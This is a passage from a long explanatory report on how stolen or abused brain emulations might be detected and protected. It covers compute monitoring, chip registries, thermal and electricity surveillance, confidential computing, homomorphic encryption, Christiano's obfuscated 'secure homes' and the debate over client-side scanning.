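| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.06% | 99 | 28 |

The result in the second row requires a classifier that makes about 300 times fewer mistakes. The third row uses the same classifier but ignores small jobs. If every emulation needed at least 1,000 chips for a month, and only 1,000 jobs in the country were that large, most alarms would be correct. Monitoring would therefore become much less useful if emulations shrank to the size of ordinary jobs.

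Retesting each flagged job would correct only some mistakes. If errors were random, a second test with the same accuracy would reduce 30,600 false alarms to about 940, and a third would reduce them to about 29. But an epilepsy simulation that was flagged because it resembles an emulation would be flagged again. A classifier can also be set to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more emulations. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to prefer that setting to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

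A licensing system would make the alarms more useful. Operators of lawful emulations and large brain simulations would declare them in advance, and investigators would look only at flagged jobs that nobody had declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers a similar task for AI, checking declared work against the current that chips draw. An abuser could still get a licence for one purpose and use it for another, or declare a stolen copy as a research simulation, but he would then have signed a false declaration, which is much easier to prove in court than torture.

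### Cloud companies and chip records

Cloud companies are the obvious choice to do the monitoring. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies protect AI systems from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper notes that governments already rely on banks in this way, and on airlines, which check passengers' identities.

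A cloud company has a customer's billing details and basic measurements of how he uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell roughly what type of job he is running and how much computing it has used, even if he encrypts his data. The company would need access to his code and data to learn finer details, such as what data he used to train a model. For a digital person, those details include whether she agreed to be run there and how the customer is treating her.

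Governments had not put much of this into practice by 2026. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report AI training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A threshold based on total operations would work poorly for digital persons, because an emulation that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶, and one that performed 10¹⁵ would take more than 3,000. A threshold based on the size of the computer or the amount of memory in use would work better.

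Heim and colleagues also warn that unless many governments adopt the same rules, companies may move their AI work to countries with weaker oversight, as the buyer did with the stolen scan.

Governments could keep a registry of advanced chips, recording each chip's owner and every later sale, to find large computers outside the main clouds. If a company with no known customers bought 1,000 chips and a large electricity supply, officials could ask what they were for. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari wrote that researchers were still trying to establish whether chip registries and location checks were feasible.

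A location check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Checks from several servers in different places can usually identify the country the chip is in, but not the building. A disconnected chip doesn't respond. If 1,000 registered chips stopped responding in the same month, that would be worth investigating, but a single one might be broken or in storage.

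Neither measure would reveal what a chip is doing, and proposals for AI monitoring generally leave out consumer hardware. If one or two graphics cards were enough to run the woman, a registry that covered her captor would also have to cover millions of people who play video games.

### Heat and electricity in private homes

Police might try to find a private server from outside the house by its electricity use or its heat. A one-kilowatt computer running continuously uses about 8,800 kilowatt-hours a year, which would nearly double the electricity use of an average American home, and all of that energy ends up as heat.

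Police have found indoor marijuana farms by detecting the heat from their powerful lamps. In 1992, federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana at his home in Oregon. They used a thermal camera to scan the house from a car and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, Kyllo's electricity bills and informants' tips, and agents found more than 100 plants.

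In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the thermal scan was itself a search and required a warrant. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion applies to devices "not in general public use" that reveal details of a home which police could otherwise have learned only by going inside. American police therefore can't scan suburban houses with a thermal camera to look for warm cellars unless they have a warrant. If they already have enough evidence for a warrant, they can search the house without needing the camera.

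The US ruling in *Kyllo* may protect less than it seems to. Thermal cameras that attach to a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, so a court might decide that they are in general public use and so fall outside the ruling. Businesses also have weaker protection than homes. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed the government to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air without a warrant, so the reasoning in *Kyllo* might not cover a warehouse full of chips.

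Electricity records are easier to get because the utility company already has them. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, which recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court ruled that collecting this data was a search, since the data showed what people were doing at home, but that the search was reasonable because the city-owned utility collected the data to run the grid. The judges said the answer might be different if the police had easy access to the data.

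Such records would show that a house was using a lot of power, but not what for. Gargiulo and Kulp could still classify a chip's work when they reduced their sampling rate to about 39,000 readings a second. But a smart meter that takes one reading every 15 minutes misses nearly all of this detail, and it combines the computer's power use with that of the fridge and the heating. A steady extra kilowatt could come from a heated aquarium, a cryptocurrency miner or a faulty water heater. A general search of electricity records would find far more of these than tormented emulations, so a high bill alone should not persuade a judge to issue a warrant.

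Electricity records would be more useful if police had already seized a scan seller's customer list. Suppose the list names 500 buyers, and 100 of them are running the scans they bought. If a test flagged innocent households as often as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags innocent jobs, it would produce only about 12 false alarms among the other 400. With a court's permission, police could then use the records to decide which houses to search first.

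## Could encryption hide a run from whoever inspects the machine?

A cloud company that suspects a customer of running a stolen scan will want to inspect the machine, as will police who have seized a server from a cellar. What they find depends on which data the operator has encrypted. Encrypting data stored on a disk or sent over a network is routine and takes little computing power. Data in use by a running program are harder to protect because a processor normally decrypts data before working on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*.

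### What each inspector can read

If the buyer encrypts only the disks of his rented server, the hosting company can't read the scan while the machine is off. But while the woman is running, her mind and the key to the disks are both unencrypted in the machine's working memory. A host that controls the machine can copy them. Encrypting the network traffic stops eavesdroppers from reading it, but they can still see who is communicating, when and how much. A regulator usually has no machine to examine and relies on what the host reports.

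| What the operator encrypts | What the host can read | What police can read after a seizure | What a regulator can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks and network traffic | Everything in memory during the run | The same if the power stays on, otherwise nothing without the key | Whatever the host reports |
| Memory as well (confidential computing) | Outside signs such as power use | The same, unless they defeat the chip's protection | The host's report, and a signed statement from the chip if the law requires one |
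| Every step of the calculation (homomorphic encryption) | Outside signs | The same, unless they get the customer's key | The host's report |

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing runs a program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* names the main products. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Nvidia's Confidential Compute extends the protection to graphics chips. All are meant to keep data unreadable even if an attacker controls the server's operating system.

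If the buyer rented such a machine, he could start the run like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate that lets anyone check its signatures.
2. The buyer uploads his emulation software but not yet the scan. The chip sets aside a protected area, loads the software and computes its cryptographic hash.
3. The chip creates a memory key that never leaves it. It encrypts whatever the program writes to memory and decrypts the data only when they return to the processor.
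4. The chip signs a statement containing the software's hash, the machine's security settings and a public key that the software has just created. This is attestation.
5. The buyer's own computer checks the signature and the hash, which tells him that a genuine chip is running his software unaltered.
6. He encrypts the key to the scan with the software's public key and sends it. Only the program in the protected area can open it, and the run begins.

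The statement can also show whether the machine has a security fix installed. After Google researchers reported a flaw in AMD's protection, AMD released a fix, and a customer's protected program can verify for itself that the fix is installed.

This protection slows a program far less than homomorphic encryption does. A design in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) added 29% to the running time of one language model and 38% to that of another. It put only the model's first layer in the protected area, so we can infer little from these figures about a program spread across thousands of chips, as an emulation might be.

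The host still controls the power and processor time, so it could obey a court order to pause a run it can't read. Moving the woman to safety would be harder, because the memory key exists only inside the chip. Cutting the power would destroy her current state, and another computer couldn't read a copy of the encrypted memory. Police might have to keep that machine switched on until the buyer gave them access.

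In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke several of these systems, including recent ones from Intel and AMD. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the findings don't change Intel's position that its products aren't meant to withstand such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates, available from December 2025, for a different attack that also needs physical access. AMD also fixes flaws that a host's administrator could exploit without tampering with the hardware, such as the one described in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*.

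A police laboratory might therefore be able to get into a machine seized while it is still powered on. But investigators can't count on this, because manufacturers may strengthen later chips. The same weakness would let a dishonest host spy on a digital person who relies on the protection to keep her thoughts private.

### Adding numbers without reading them

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it is inside the processor, as Intel's *Encrypted Computing* explains. Homomorphic encryption keeps it encrypted there too. According to Kun's *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026), the computer gets no information about the inputs, outputs or intermediate values unless someone breaks the cryptography.

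Suppose the buyer wants a host to add 5 and 8 without learning either number. He chooses a secret key, 7, and does the arithmetic on a dial numbered 0 to 99, so that 105 becomes 5 and −86 becomes 14. To encrypt a number, he picks a random number *a*, multiplies it by the key and subtracts the product from the number he wants to hide. He calls the result *b* and sends the host the pair (*a*, *b*).

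- For 5, he picks *a* = 13. Then *b* = 5 − 13 × 7 = −86, which becomes 14, so he sends (13, 14).
- For 8, he picks *a* = 29. Then *b* = 8 − 29 × 7 = −195, which becomes 5, so he sends (29, 5).
- The host adds the pairs and returns (42, 19).
- The buyer calculates 19 + 42 × 7 = 313, which becomes 13.

The host has added the numbers correctly without learning 5, 8, 13 or the key. *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for a widely used scheme called CKKS. The computer adds the two halves of each pair separately, but each half is a polynomial, typically with 65,536 coefficients. Real schemes also add small random errors. Without them, as in this toy version, anyone who knew that (13, 14) stood for 5 could easily work out the key.

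Multiplying encrypted numbers takes much more computation than adding them. Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further multiplications, so the computer regularly has to restore that capacity with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. A simple model neuron fires when a number rises above a threshold, but CKKS has no direct way to test for this, so the program has to approximate the test with a long series of additions and multiplications.

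### How much slower is it?

The best recent measurements come from AI models. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three models on Nvidia chips, with and without encryption. The largest was Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, which read a prompt of 128 tokens, or word fragments. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster run of the same model using a different method.

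| Task | Chip | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a tiny image (ResNet-20) | One B200 | 0.456 s | 0.002 s | 230 times |
| Analyse a 128-token text (BERT-Base) | One B200 | 28.3 s | 0.005 s | 5,700 times |
| Read a 128-token prompt (Llama3-8B) | One B200 | 241 s | 0.02 s | 12,000 times |
| Read a 128-token prompt (Llama3-8B), You and colleagues' method | One H100 | 94.5 s | 0.03 s | 3,200 times |

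The last row divides You and colleagues' encrypted time by Jayashankar and colleagues' unencrypted one, so it is less reliable than the others.

Generating text under encryption is also slow. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, and *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token, both with graphics chips. China Science Daily (2026) puts the general slowdown at more than 10,000 times.

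These tests probably understate how much computation it would take to hide an emulation. Jayashankar and colleagues encrypted only the user's query and left the model readable. If the buyer likewise left the woman's scan readable, the host could check it against a register of fingerprints. But encrypting the scan would mean multiplying encrypted numbers by each other, which takes additional steps that Kim and colleagues identify as the scheme's main computational burden.

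Encryption would also make the scan larger. Kim and colleagues' largest encrypted blocks each take up 24 mebibytes and hold 32,768 numbers, or 768 bytes per number. A 100-terabyte scan with one byte per synapse could therefore grow to about 77,000 terabytes while the computer was working on it, although more compact forms exist for storage.

Engineers are designing chips to reduce the slowdown from encryption. Intel demonstrated one called Heracles in February 2026 and said it was 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor at seven operations used in homomorphic encryption. Both chips were doing encrypted work, so this doesn't mean Heracles cancels the slowdown, and graphics chips already do such work hundreds of times faster than ordinary processors. Heracles also can't run normal software, according to Tom's Hardware. Kim and colleagues' proposed accelerator would recognise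 images under encryption in 33 to 239 milliseconds, compared with 301 to 1,447 seconds in an earlier system that used one processor thread. A commercial chip from the American company Niobium is in development under a contract worth about $6.9 million, according to Evertiq's *SemiFive secures design win with Niobium for FHE accelerator* (2026).

Faster arithmetic alone won't be enough. *Rosemary* (2026) found that leading systems spend 71% to 85% of their time moving data between storage and processors. *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025) describes tests in which one accelerator design ran four times slower on average when it fetched certain keys from memory outside the chip, and up to 244 times slower when it fetched them from a remote disk. Something as large as an encrypted brain scan would not fit on any chip.

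USC Viterbi's *TREBUCHET* (2023) put the extra computation needed to work on encrypted data at about 100,000 times the ordinary amount, and described a project that aimed to get within ten times of ordinary speed. If engineers ever reach that goal for programs like emulations, encryption will no longer be too slow for offenders to use.

### What a 10,000-fold slowdown means for her

Suppose the buyer owns just enough hardware to run the woman at normal human speed. If he encrypts the whole calculation, and this requires 10,000 times as much computation, each second she experiences would take about 2.8 hours.

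| Time she experiences | Time that passes outside |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| 1 minute | 1 week |
| 1 hour | 14 months |
| 1 day | 27 years |

If encryption slowed a digital person 10,000-fold, she would live through about 53 minutes in a year. A buyer couldn't sell her work at that speed, and a sadist might have to wait half a day or more for her to finish a sentence. The slowdown also limits the harm, because the same hardware could produce 10,000 times as much suffering without encryption.

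To run her at normal speed, he would need at least 10,000 times as much hardware. If she could run unencrypted on one chip, an encrypted run would need 10,000 chips and about ten megawatts; if she needed 1,000 chips, it would need ten million chips and ten gigawatts. The 100,000-chip cluster that Zanichelli and colleagues considered would have to grow to a billion chips, drawing nearly a third of the world's electricity.

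Even unlimited hardware might not be enough, since each step of a brain simulation has to wait for the one before. The fastest bootstrap Jayashankar et al. measured took 7.5 milliseconds. At that speed, if each of the usual 10,000 steps per simulated second needed one bootstrap, one second of her experience would take at least 75 seconds. Extra chips help only a little. In tests by You et al., a bootstrap took 18.8 milliseconds on one H100 and 11.5 on eight. Longer simulation steps or special chips could shorten the wait.

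Encryption also prevents event-driven programs from saving computation, because a computer that can't read its data can't detect which neurons have fired and has to update them all. *SoK* (Bian, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 125 works, calls this obliviousness a fundamental constraint on encrypted programs. If event-driven computing would have made an unencrypted run 100 times faster, the encrypted run is a million times slower by comparison, and each second of the unencrypted run takes more than 11 days under encryption.

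Homomorphic encryption is therefore a poor way to hide a run for now. An offender using a law-abiding cloud company would choose confidential computing instead, and one with his own machine could encrypt its disks and keep it in a locked room.

If someone did run a digital person under homomorphic encryption, a raid might leave her in a terrible position. Police could copy her encrypted state, and the host could continue the run, but nobody could speak to her without the buyer's key. If the buyer destroyed the key, it would be kinder to leave her paused than to continue the run.

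### What stays visible

Even the strongest encryption leaves some things for an inspector to see:

- **Power.** The host and the electricity company can measure how much the machine uses, and the rise and fall may suggest what kind of work it is doing. Homomorphic encryption would hide much of that pattern, because the program does the same arithmetic whatever the data are.
- **Memory size.** The host has to know how much memory to provide. A job that constantly occupies thousands of terabytes would be unusual.
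- **Duration.** A digital person may run without a break for years, although so may a database.
- **Network traffic.** The host can see the size and timing of messages between machines, and between the customer and the run.
- **Payment.** Somebody pays for the hardware, and a company that follows banking rules should know who.

Jayashankar and colleagues say their system isn't meant to hide the size of the input, the length of the output or which model the customer is using. Confidential computing can reveal more. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a toolkit, built by researchers, that lets a malicious host study signals from a protected machine. AMD says these signals are known and that it doesn't promise SEV-SNP will hide them, though its newer processors include features that address some of them.

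These signs would help investigators decide which customer to question, but they wouldn't prove an offence. An innocent customer could often dispel suspicion by showing what he was running. Refusing to answer shouldn't count as proof of guilt, since hospitals and banks also need to keep information confidential.

### Proving that only an approved program is running

Attestation could also help regulators. A regulator could inspect emulation software, approve it and publish its hash. A host would run that software in a protected area, and the chip would sign a statement containing the hash. The regulator could then confirm, without reading the digital person's thoughts, that the approved program was running. Homomorphic encryption alone couldn't do this, because it doesn't prove which calculation the host carried out.

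To be approved, a program would have to do more than simulate neurons. The signed hash identifies the program but not the scan that the buyer later loads into it, so the program would have to check that the person scanned had consented. It would also have to restrict what the operator can do to the emulated person, because otherwise he could use lawful emulation software to simulate a torture chamber.

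If the law required hosts to refuse every job without an approved attestation, people could not run programs they had just written. The rule would also be easy to evade with general-purpose software. If a regulator approved an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions from other programs, someone could use it to run a digital person. The chip's attestation would correctly identify the interpreter but would not show what it was running.

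A narrower rule might work. Hosts could accept small jobs as they do now but require attestation for protected jobs above a certain size, such as 1,000 chips. Operators of emulations would use approved software, and other large customers could let an independent inspector examine their program and certify that it isn't an emulation. An offender might split an emulation into many small jobs, but those jobs would have to exchange messages constantly, and the host would see the traffic.

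The rule would depend on the host being honest. A large cloud company has guards, auditors and a reputation to lose, so a regulator could reasonably trust that nobody there was tampering with the chips. Someone running a private server at home has unlimited time to attack the hardware, and manufacturers do not promise that it will withstand such attacks. If he extracted the signing key, he could forge attestations that looked genuine. More simply, he could run a digital person without attestation, because there would be no separate host to refuse.

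Stopping an operator who hides a run would require chips that refuse unapproved work. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list the pieces this would need as unsolved problems, including tamper-resistant hardware, verification of workloads and enforcement of limits on how people use chips. They also warn that governments or others could use hardware monitoring to spy unreasonably on people with legitimate purposes. Chips that run only what an authority has approved would give that authority great power over computer owners, and older chips without this restriction would keep working for years.

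### Why honest people need the same protection

Banning encryption of data in use would be simpler than regulating it, but it would do a lot of damage by blocking legitimate uses. Jayashankar and colleagues describe a hospital that checks patients' genes with an outside company's model, a law firm that searches a client's files without reading all of them, and a bank that looks for money laundering in encrypted transactions. Apple already uses homomorphic encryption in a visual search service, according to Kim and colleagues.

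Digital persons would need this kind of encryption more than anybody. A human patient who sends her genome to a cloud company risks exposing her medical secrets, but a digital person who rents an ordinary server exposes all her memories to any employee who can read the server's RAM, and that employee could also copy her. In the example, the woman became a victim because someone at the clinic had access to a readable scan. If the clinic had kept the scan encrypted and released its key only to approved software in a protected area, he would have had much more trouble stealing a copy he could run. Banning such encryption would make it harder for offenders to hide stolen copies, but it would also make copies much easier to steal.

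Compulsory attestation for large jobs seems better, provided it discloses only which program is running, but it still has risks for digital persons. A list of machines running approved emulation software would show a hostile government where they live. A government could also approve only software that secretly lets its police read minds, or withdraw approval from the version that a group of dissidents was running on. An independent body should therefore approve the software, publish the code it has examined and give people time to move before an old version becomes unlawful. The regulator could check each attestation and then delete the machine's identity unless a court had ordered it to keep the record.

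## Could a digital person be protected by its own code if it is stolen?

A digital person could use encryption to keep out the buyer of her stolen scan, just as he could use it to keep out inspectors. If he could not read or edit her mind, and she could stop running at any time, he would gain little from the theft. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how to build this protection in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021). In the comments, he called it a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction, but he gave enough detail for readers to look for weaknesses.

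### A home that the host cannot enter

Christiano describes a digital person who lives in a comfortable virtual home and controls everything in it. She decides whether to hear people who contact her. If she visits a virtual world on someone else's server, she can limit what it makes her feel and go home at any time. She can pause herself for as long as she likes, or permanently.

To keep the host from tampering with any of this, she would obfuscate the program that contains her and her home. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but hides how it works. Ideal obfuscation would reveal nothing except those outputs, but cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explains in *Obfuscation* (2026) that someone who has the code can always learn a little more, for example by giving the program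 its own code as input.

Researchers settled for indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of about the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody who sees an obfuscated version of one can tell which of the two it came from. An obfuscated program therefore hides its secrets about as well as any other program of similar size that does the same job.

In Christiano's design, the secret is a cryptographic key inside an obfuscated program that he calls the controller. The host would run her like this:

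1. The host gives the controller her encrypted state and the next input, such as a message from a friend.
2. The controller checks the signature on her state, which shows that nobody has edited it.
3. It decrypts the state and runs her and her home for one step.
4. It encrypts and signs her new state and returns it, along with anything she chose to say.

Nobody outside the controller has the key, so the buyer could not read the digital person's mind. Under homomorphic encryption, the buyer would hold the key and could read her mind. If the buyer changed her memories on the disk, the signature would no longer match and she would not run.

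### Ten billion times slower

Christiano estimated that the slowdown from obfuscation would be closer to a factor of ten billion than a factor of ten. At ten billion, hardware that could otherwise run the woman at normal speed would take more than 300 years to run one second of her life.

Christiano expected the slowdown to shrink, mainly because engineers could obfuscate a small controller and do most of the computation with faster methods. They might run the digital person's brain under homomorphic encryption, which he guessed would eventually slow a program by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Or an ordinary computer could simulate her brain and give the controller a proof that it had done so correctly, which might slow the program by a factor closer to two than to 100. Such a proof doesn't keep her thoughts private, but the computer could reveal that it was simulating a brain as long as it hid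 the brain's state, and Christiano thought that hiding this might add only another factor of two. He wouldn't have been surprised by a total slowdown of a factor of two, though he also found ten or 10,000 quite plausible. His range is so wide that it mainly shows that nobody has found a reason why the protection must stay too slow to be practical.

Progress has been mostly theoretical. Shortly before Christiano's post, cryptographers found a way to build indistinguishability obfuscation on assumptions they considered reasonable, which Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called a "pretty amazing theoretical result". According to Buterin, the running time of such schemes is still above λ¹⁰, where λ measures how hard the scheme is to break and is usually 100 or 120, so the running time is more than 10²⁰. This isn't directly comparable with Christiano's ten billion, but it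 suggests that his figure was optimistic.

Two newer approaches give up some certainty for speed. In *Diamond iO* (2025), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park removed one of the layers that took the most computation. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin (2026) calls the result "planetary" instead of "galactic", which is still too slow to use, and says that it depends on less tested assumptions. A team at the Ethereum Foundation is trying to make it practical. PSE's *Machina iO* lists "≥64-bit obfuscation" among the team's goals for 2026, on a roadmap that was 10% complete. This goal appears to mean obfuscating programs that take at least 64 bits of input, or about eight letters of text.

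The other approach, local mixing, adds junk to a program's logic and repeatedly replaces small pieces with different ones that do the same thing. It has no mathematical proof of security, and Buterin (2026) calls it a "wild and risky bet" in *Obfuscation (Part III)*.

### Protection that has to last

Even obfuscation that is practical to run could be broken later. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, though it affected no system in production. In November the company published a quantum algorithm against structured lattices, the mathematics behind several newer kinds of encryption. The algorithm beats older methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. But according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's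 Lattice Papers*, Buterin said the algorithm affects the efficient kinds of homomorphic encryption, which Christiano hoped would handle most of the computation.

A thief who steals an encrypted digital person can wait for decades until somebody breaks the cipher. A bank can replace a weakened cipher within a few years, but a stolen person keeps the one she had when she was taken.

The thief could also attack her home's software by trying trillions of malicious inputs until one made it release her code. Christiano thought that people would eventually learn to write a home secure enough to withstand this, and that doing so would probably be easier than making the cryptography fast. The thief could also persuade her to hand over the code. She could guard against that by giving up the ability to read her own code, but Christiano conceded that enough persuasion could probably still get her into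 trouble.

### One timeline

Persuasion becomes much easier if the thief can start over. He could save the woman's encrypted state, ask her for a favour, and restore the saved state if she refused. After a billion attempts he might find one that worked, and she would remember only that one. Her home can't prevent this, because software on an ordinary computer can't stop someone from copying it.

Christiano's solution is a small tamper-resistant device with a secret signing key and a counter. The device signs each input to her together with the counter's current number, then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if it has the right signature and number. Suppose the thief sends her a request as input 5,000, dislikes her answer and restores her earlier state. She is waiting for input 5,000 again, but the device's counter is now at 5,001, and the device will never sign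 a different input with the old number.

An employee who copied a digital person's files without taking the device could not give the stolen copy any new input. If the digital person wanted to copy herself, she would give the new copy the public key of a second device.

| What a thief might try | With the home alone | With signed inputs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Read or edit her mind | Fails | Fails |
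| Put her somewhere painful | She can go home or pause herself | She can go home or pause herself |
| Run many copies with different inputs | Works | Fails without more devices and her consent |
| Rewind her and try something else | Works | Fails |
| Repeat exactly the same inputs | Works | Works |
| Delete her or never run her | Works | Works |

The table applies only if the cryptography, the software and the device are all secure. The repeats in the fifth row may matter morally. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two identical runs contain twice as much experience as one. If so, a thief with a recording of her signed inputs could make her relive a bad day a thousand times.

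Attackers with physical access have broken the protection on much more complicated processors, and a thief could work on the device for as long as he liked. Christiano therefore also considered a simpler device, which holds two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. The host would have to use up 100 of these devices each time the digital person received an input. The input would determine which secret to take from each device, and a different input would require secrets that the devices could no longer reveal. At one input a second, this would take 8.6 million devices a day.

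A small quantum computer might replace the devices, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Christiano gave his outline of this version at least an 85% chance of working. A related tool is the one-shot signature, in which signing a message destroys the key. Cryptographers proposed it in 2020 but published the first concrete construction only in 2025. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out the quantum circuits for it, but leaves out the obfuscation the signatures need to be secure, because even the best current methods add too much overhead.

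### What readers objected to

Several readers doubted that a captive would be much better off, since the thief could still delete her or leave her paused forever. Another reader replied that a thief who couldn't exploit her wouldn't bother to run her, and that she might prefer death to slavery. That is a good answer when the buyer wants cheap labour, but it doesn't help someone whose host loses interest in her or wants to blackmail her family by threatening to erase her. One reader suggested that an outside agency could regularly check that every host was still running the people in its care and punish those that weren't, but this would again require inspectors.

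Backups would normally limit the damage from deletion, but signed inputs make them almost useless because the controller cannot distinguish restoring last month's backup from rewinding her. Her friends could bring the backup up to date by replaying every signed input since it was made, but a hostile host would be unlikely to give them the recording. She could let a trusted group authorize a restart if she was lost, but she would lose everything she had experienced since the backup and would have to trust the group never to help a kidnapper. Signed inputs would also hinder a rescue, since police who recovered the server without the device that signs her inputs would be unable to speak to her.

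The thief could also isolate her in her home, because the thief controls every message in and out. Two people in separate homes could normally have a call that felt like sitting in the same room, and use secret keys to check each other's identity, but the thief could cut the connection. If she invited a friend into her own home instead, the friend would need to trust her completely or bring a second layer of obfuscation, which would multiply the slowdowns. She could pause herself to escape loneliness, but she could not control when anyone woke her.

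The hardest objection to answer is that a thief may not need her code. He could record her conversations and train an AI model to imitate her. He could then test a billion approaches on the model and use only the best one on her, which would partly restore the advantage of rewinding her. The reader who raised this objection suggested passing her words through software that removed her style, or having her talk only to people she trusted, but either would make it hard for her to befriend outsiders. The imitation would also tempt a buyer who wanted only her work. It would be a simulation rather than an emulation, so at least she would not be doing the work herself, and nobody would have a reason to run her for it.

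### A public record of copies

One reader proposed limiting copying with a blockchain instead of special hardware. A blockchain is a public record that many computers extend one block at a time, in a way that makes old entries very hard to change. The digital person would first need a secure home, and would refuse to run unless she could read the blockchain and write to it. At regular intervals she would post her name, a hash of her current state and a link to her previous post, then wait until the blockchain had grown by many blocks. If she saw too many posts from other copies of herself, she would stop running.

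This limits the number of distinct copies but not the number of identical ones, since identical copies would make the same post. A source of true randomness would fix that by making the copies diverge. The thief could also show her a fake blockchain, but he would have to extend it himself. On a system like Bitcoin's, that takes an enormous amount of computing, and he would in effect have to repeat it for each extra copy he wanted to deceive.

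A digital person could also use the blockchain's timestamps to estimate how fast she was running, and news stories stored there would make it harder for a host to lie to her about the year. Her copies could use it to exchange encrypted messages about how their hosts treated them. A sadist with a disconnected machine would have to put it online or forge the record, and going online would give investigators traffic to trace. But regular posts under her name would also reveal to a hostile government that she was running, so she would need a pseudonym.

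### Skulls that destroy themselves

Hanson suggested in 1994 that the danger of piracy might lead uploads to prefer living in physical bodies, with "skulls" that destroy themselves if someone breaks in or the upload gives the command. He thought uploads might also be wary of travelling as data over a network without strong cryptography.

A skull like this would need no obfuscation and wouldn't slow her down. It would stop a thief from copying her, but only by killing that copy of her, and an accident or a clumsy rescue could kill it too. It also wouldn't protect a backup stored elsewhere. A reader of Christiano's post proposed a less drastic chip with a fuse. Once the fuse had blown, nobody outside could change the person on the chip, though she could still learn. But if the chip let outsiders read her, they could copy her to a machine without a fuse.

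### Whom this could protect

None of this would have helped the woman in the example, because the employee copied a readable scan. Christiano's last step is to destroy every unprotected copy, which he says will "hopefully" happen. A thief who took an unprotected copy before then can run it without the home, or set up the signing device separately for as many copies as he wants. Scanning also has to produce readable data at least briefly, so even a well-protected person has to trust her clinic during that time. Lawmakers could shorten it by requiring scanners to encrypt the data at once and clinics to delete spare copies.

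An abuser with a readable scan could also use obfuscation against the victim. He could lock her inside a simulated torture chamber instead of a home, and the host would see the same meaningless data either way. Police could stop the program but could not extract her from it.

Christiano expected obfuscation to remain too expensive for most digital people, and hoped they would have other reasons to feel safe. The first people to have their brains scanned would almost certainly not have this protection, and anyone who kept a copy of their scans could still run it long after better protection became available.

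## What has the dispute over scanning private devices shown about the cost to privacy?

Encryption that protects a digital person's mind from theft can also prevent police from searching a thief's computer. Police have complained about encryption for years, and some governments have proposed client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. The proposals have mainly concerned images of child abuse. The dispute over them gives some idea of how much privacy innocent people would lose if their devices were searched for stolen or tormented emulations.

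### Has encryption left the police in the dark?

In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, warned that investigators were "going dark" because encryption increasingly stopped them from reading messages and searching phones, even when courts had given them permission.

The best evidence on scanning comes from companies that can read what their users send. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC, the American clearing house, and 20,038 of them started or helped a local police investigation. Levy and Robinson (2022) write in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that British police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse that year and protected more than 8,700 children, but they admit that nobody can tell how many of these results came from the reports. NCMEC's worldwide total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5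 million in 2024, the first full year after Meta began encrypting Messenger by default, though part of the fall came from companies bundling related reports.

The FBI told Congress that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in one year. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that the FBI had counted many devices more than once and that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

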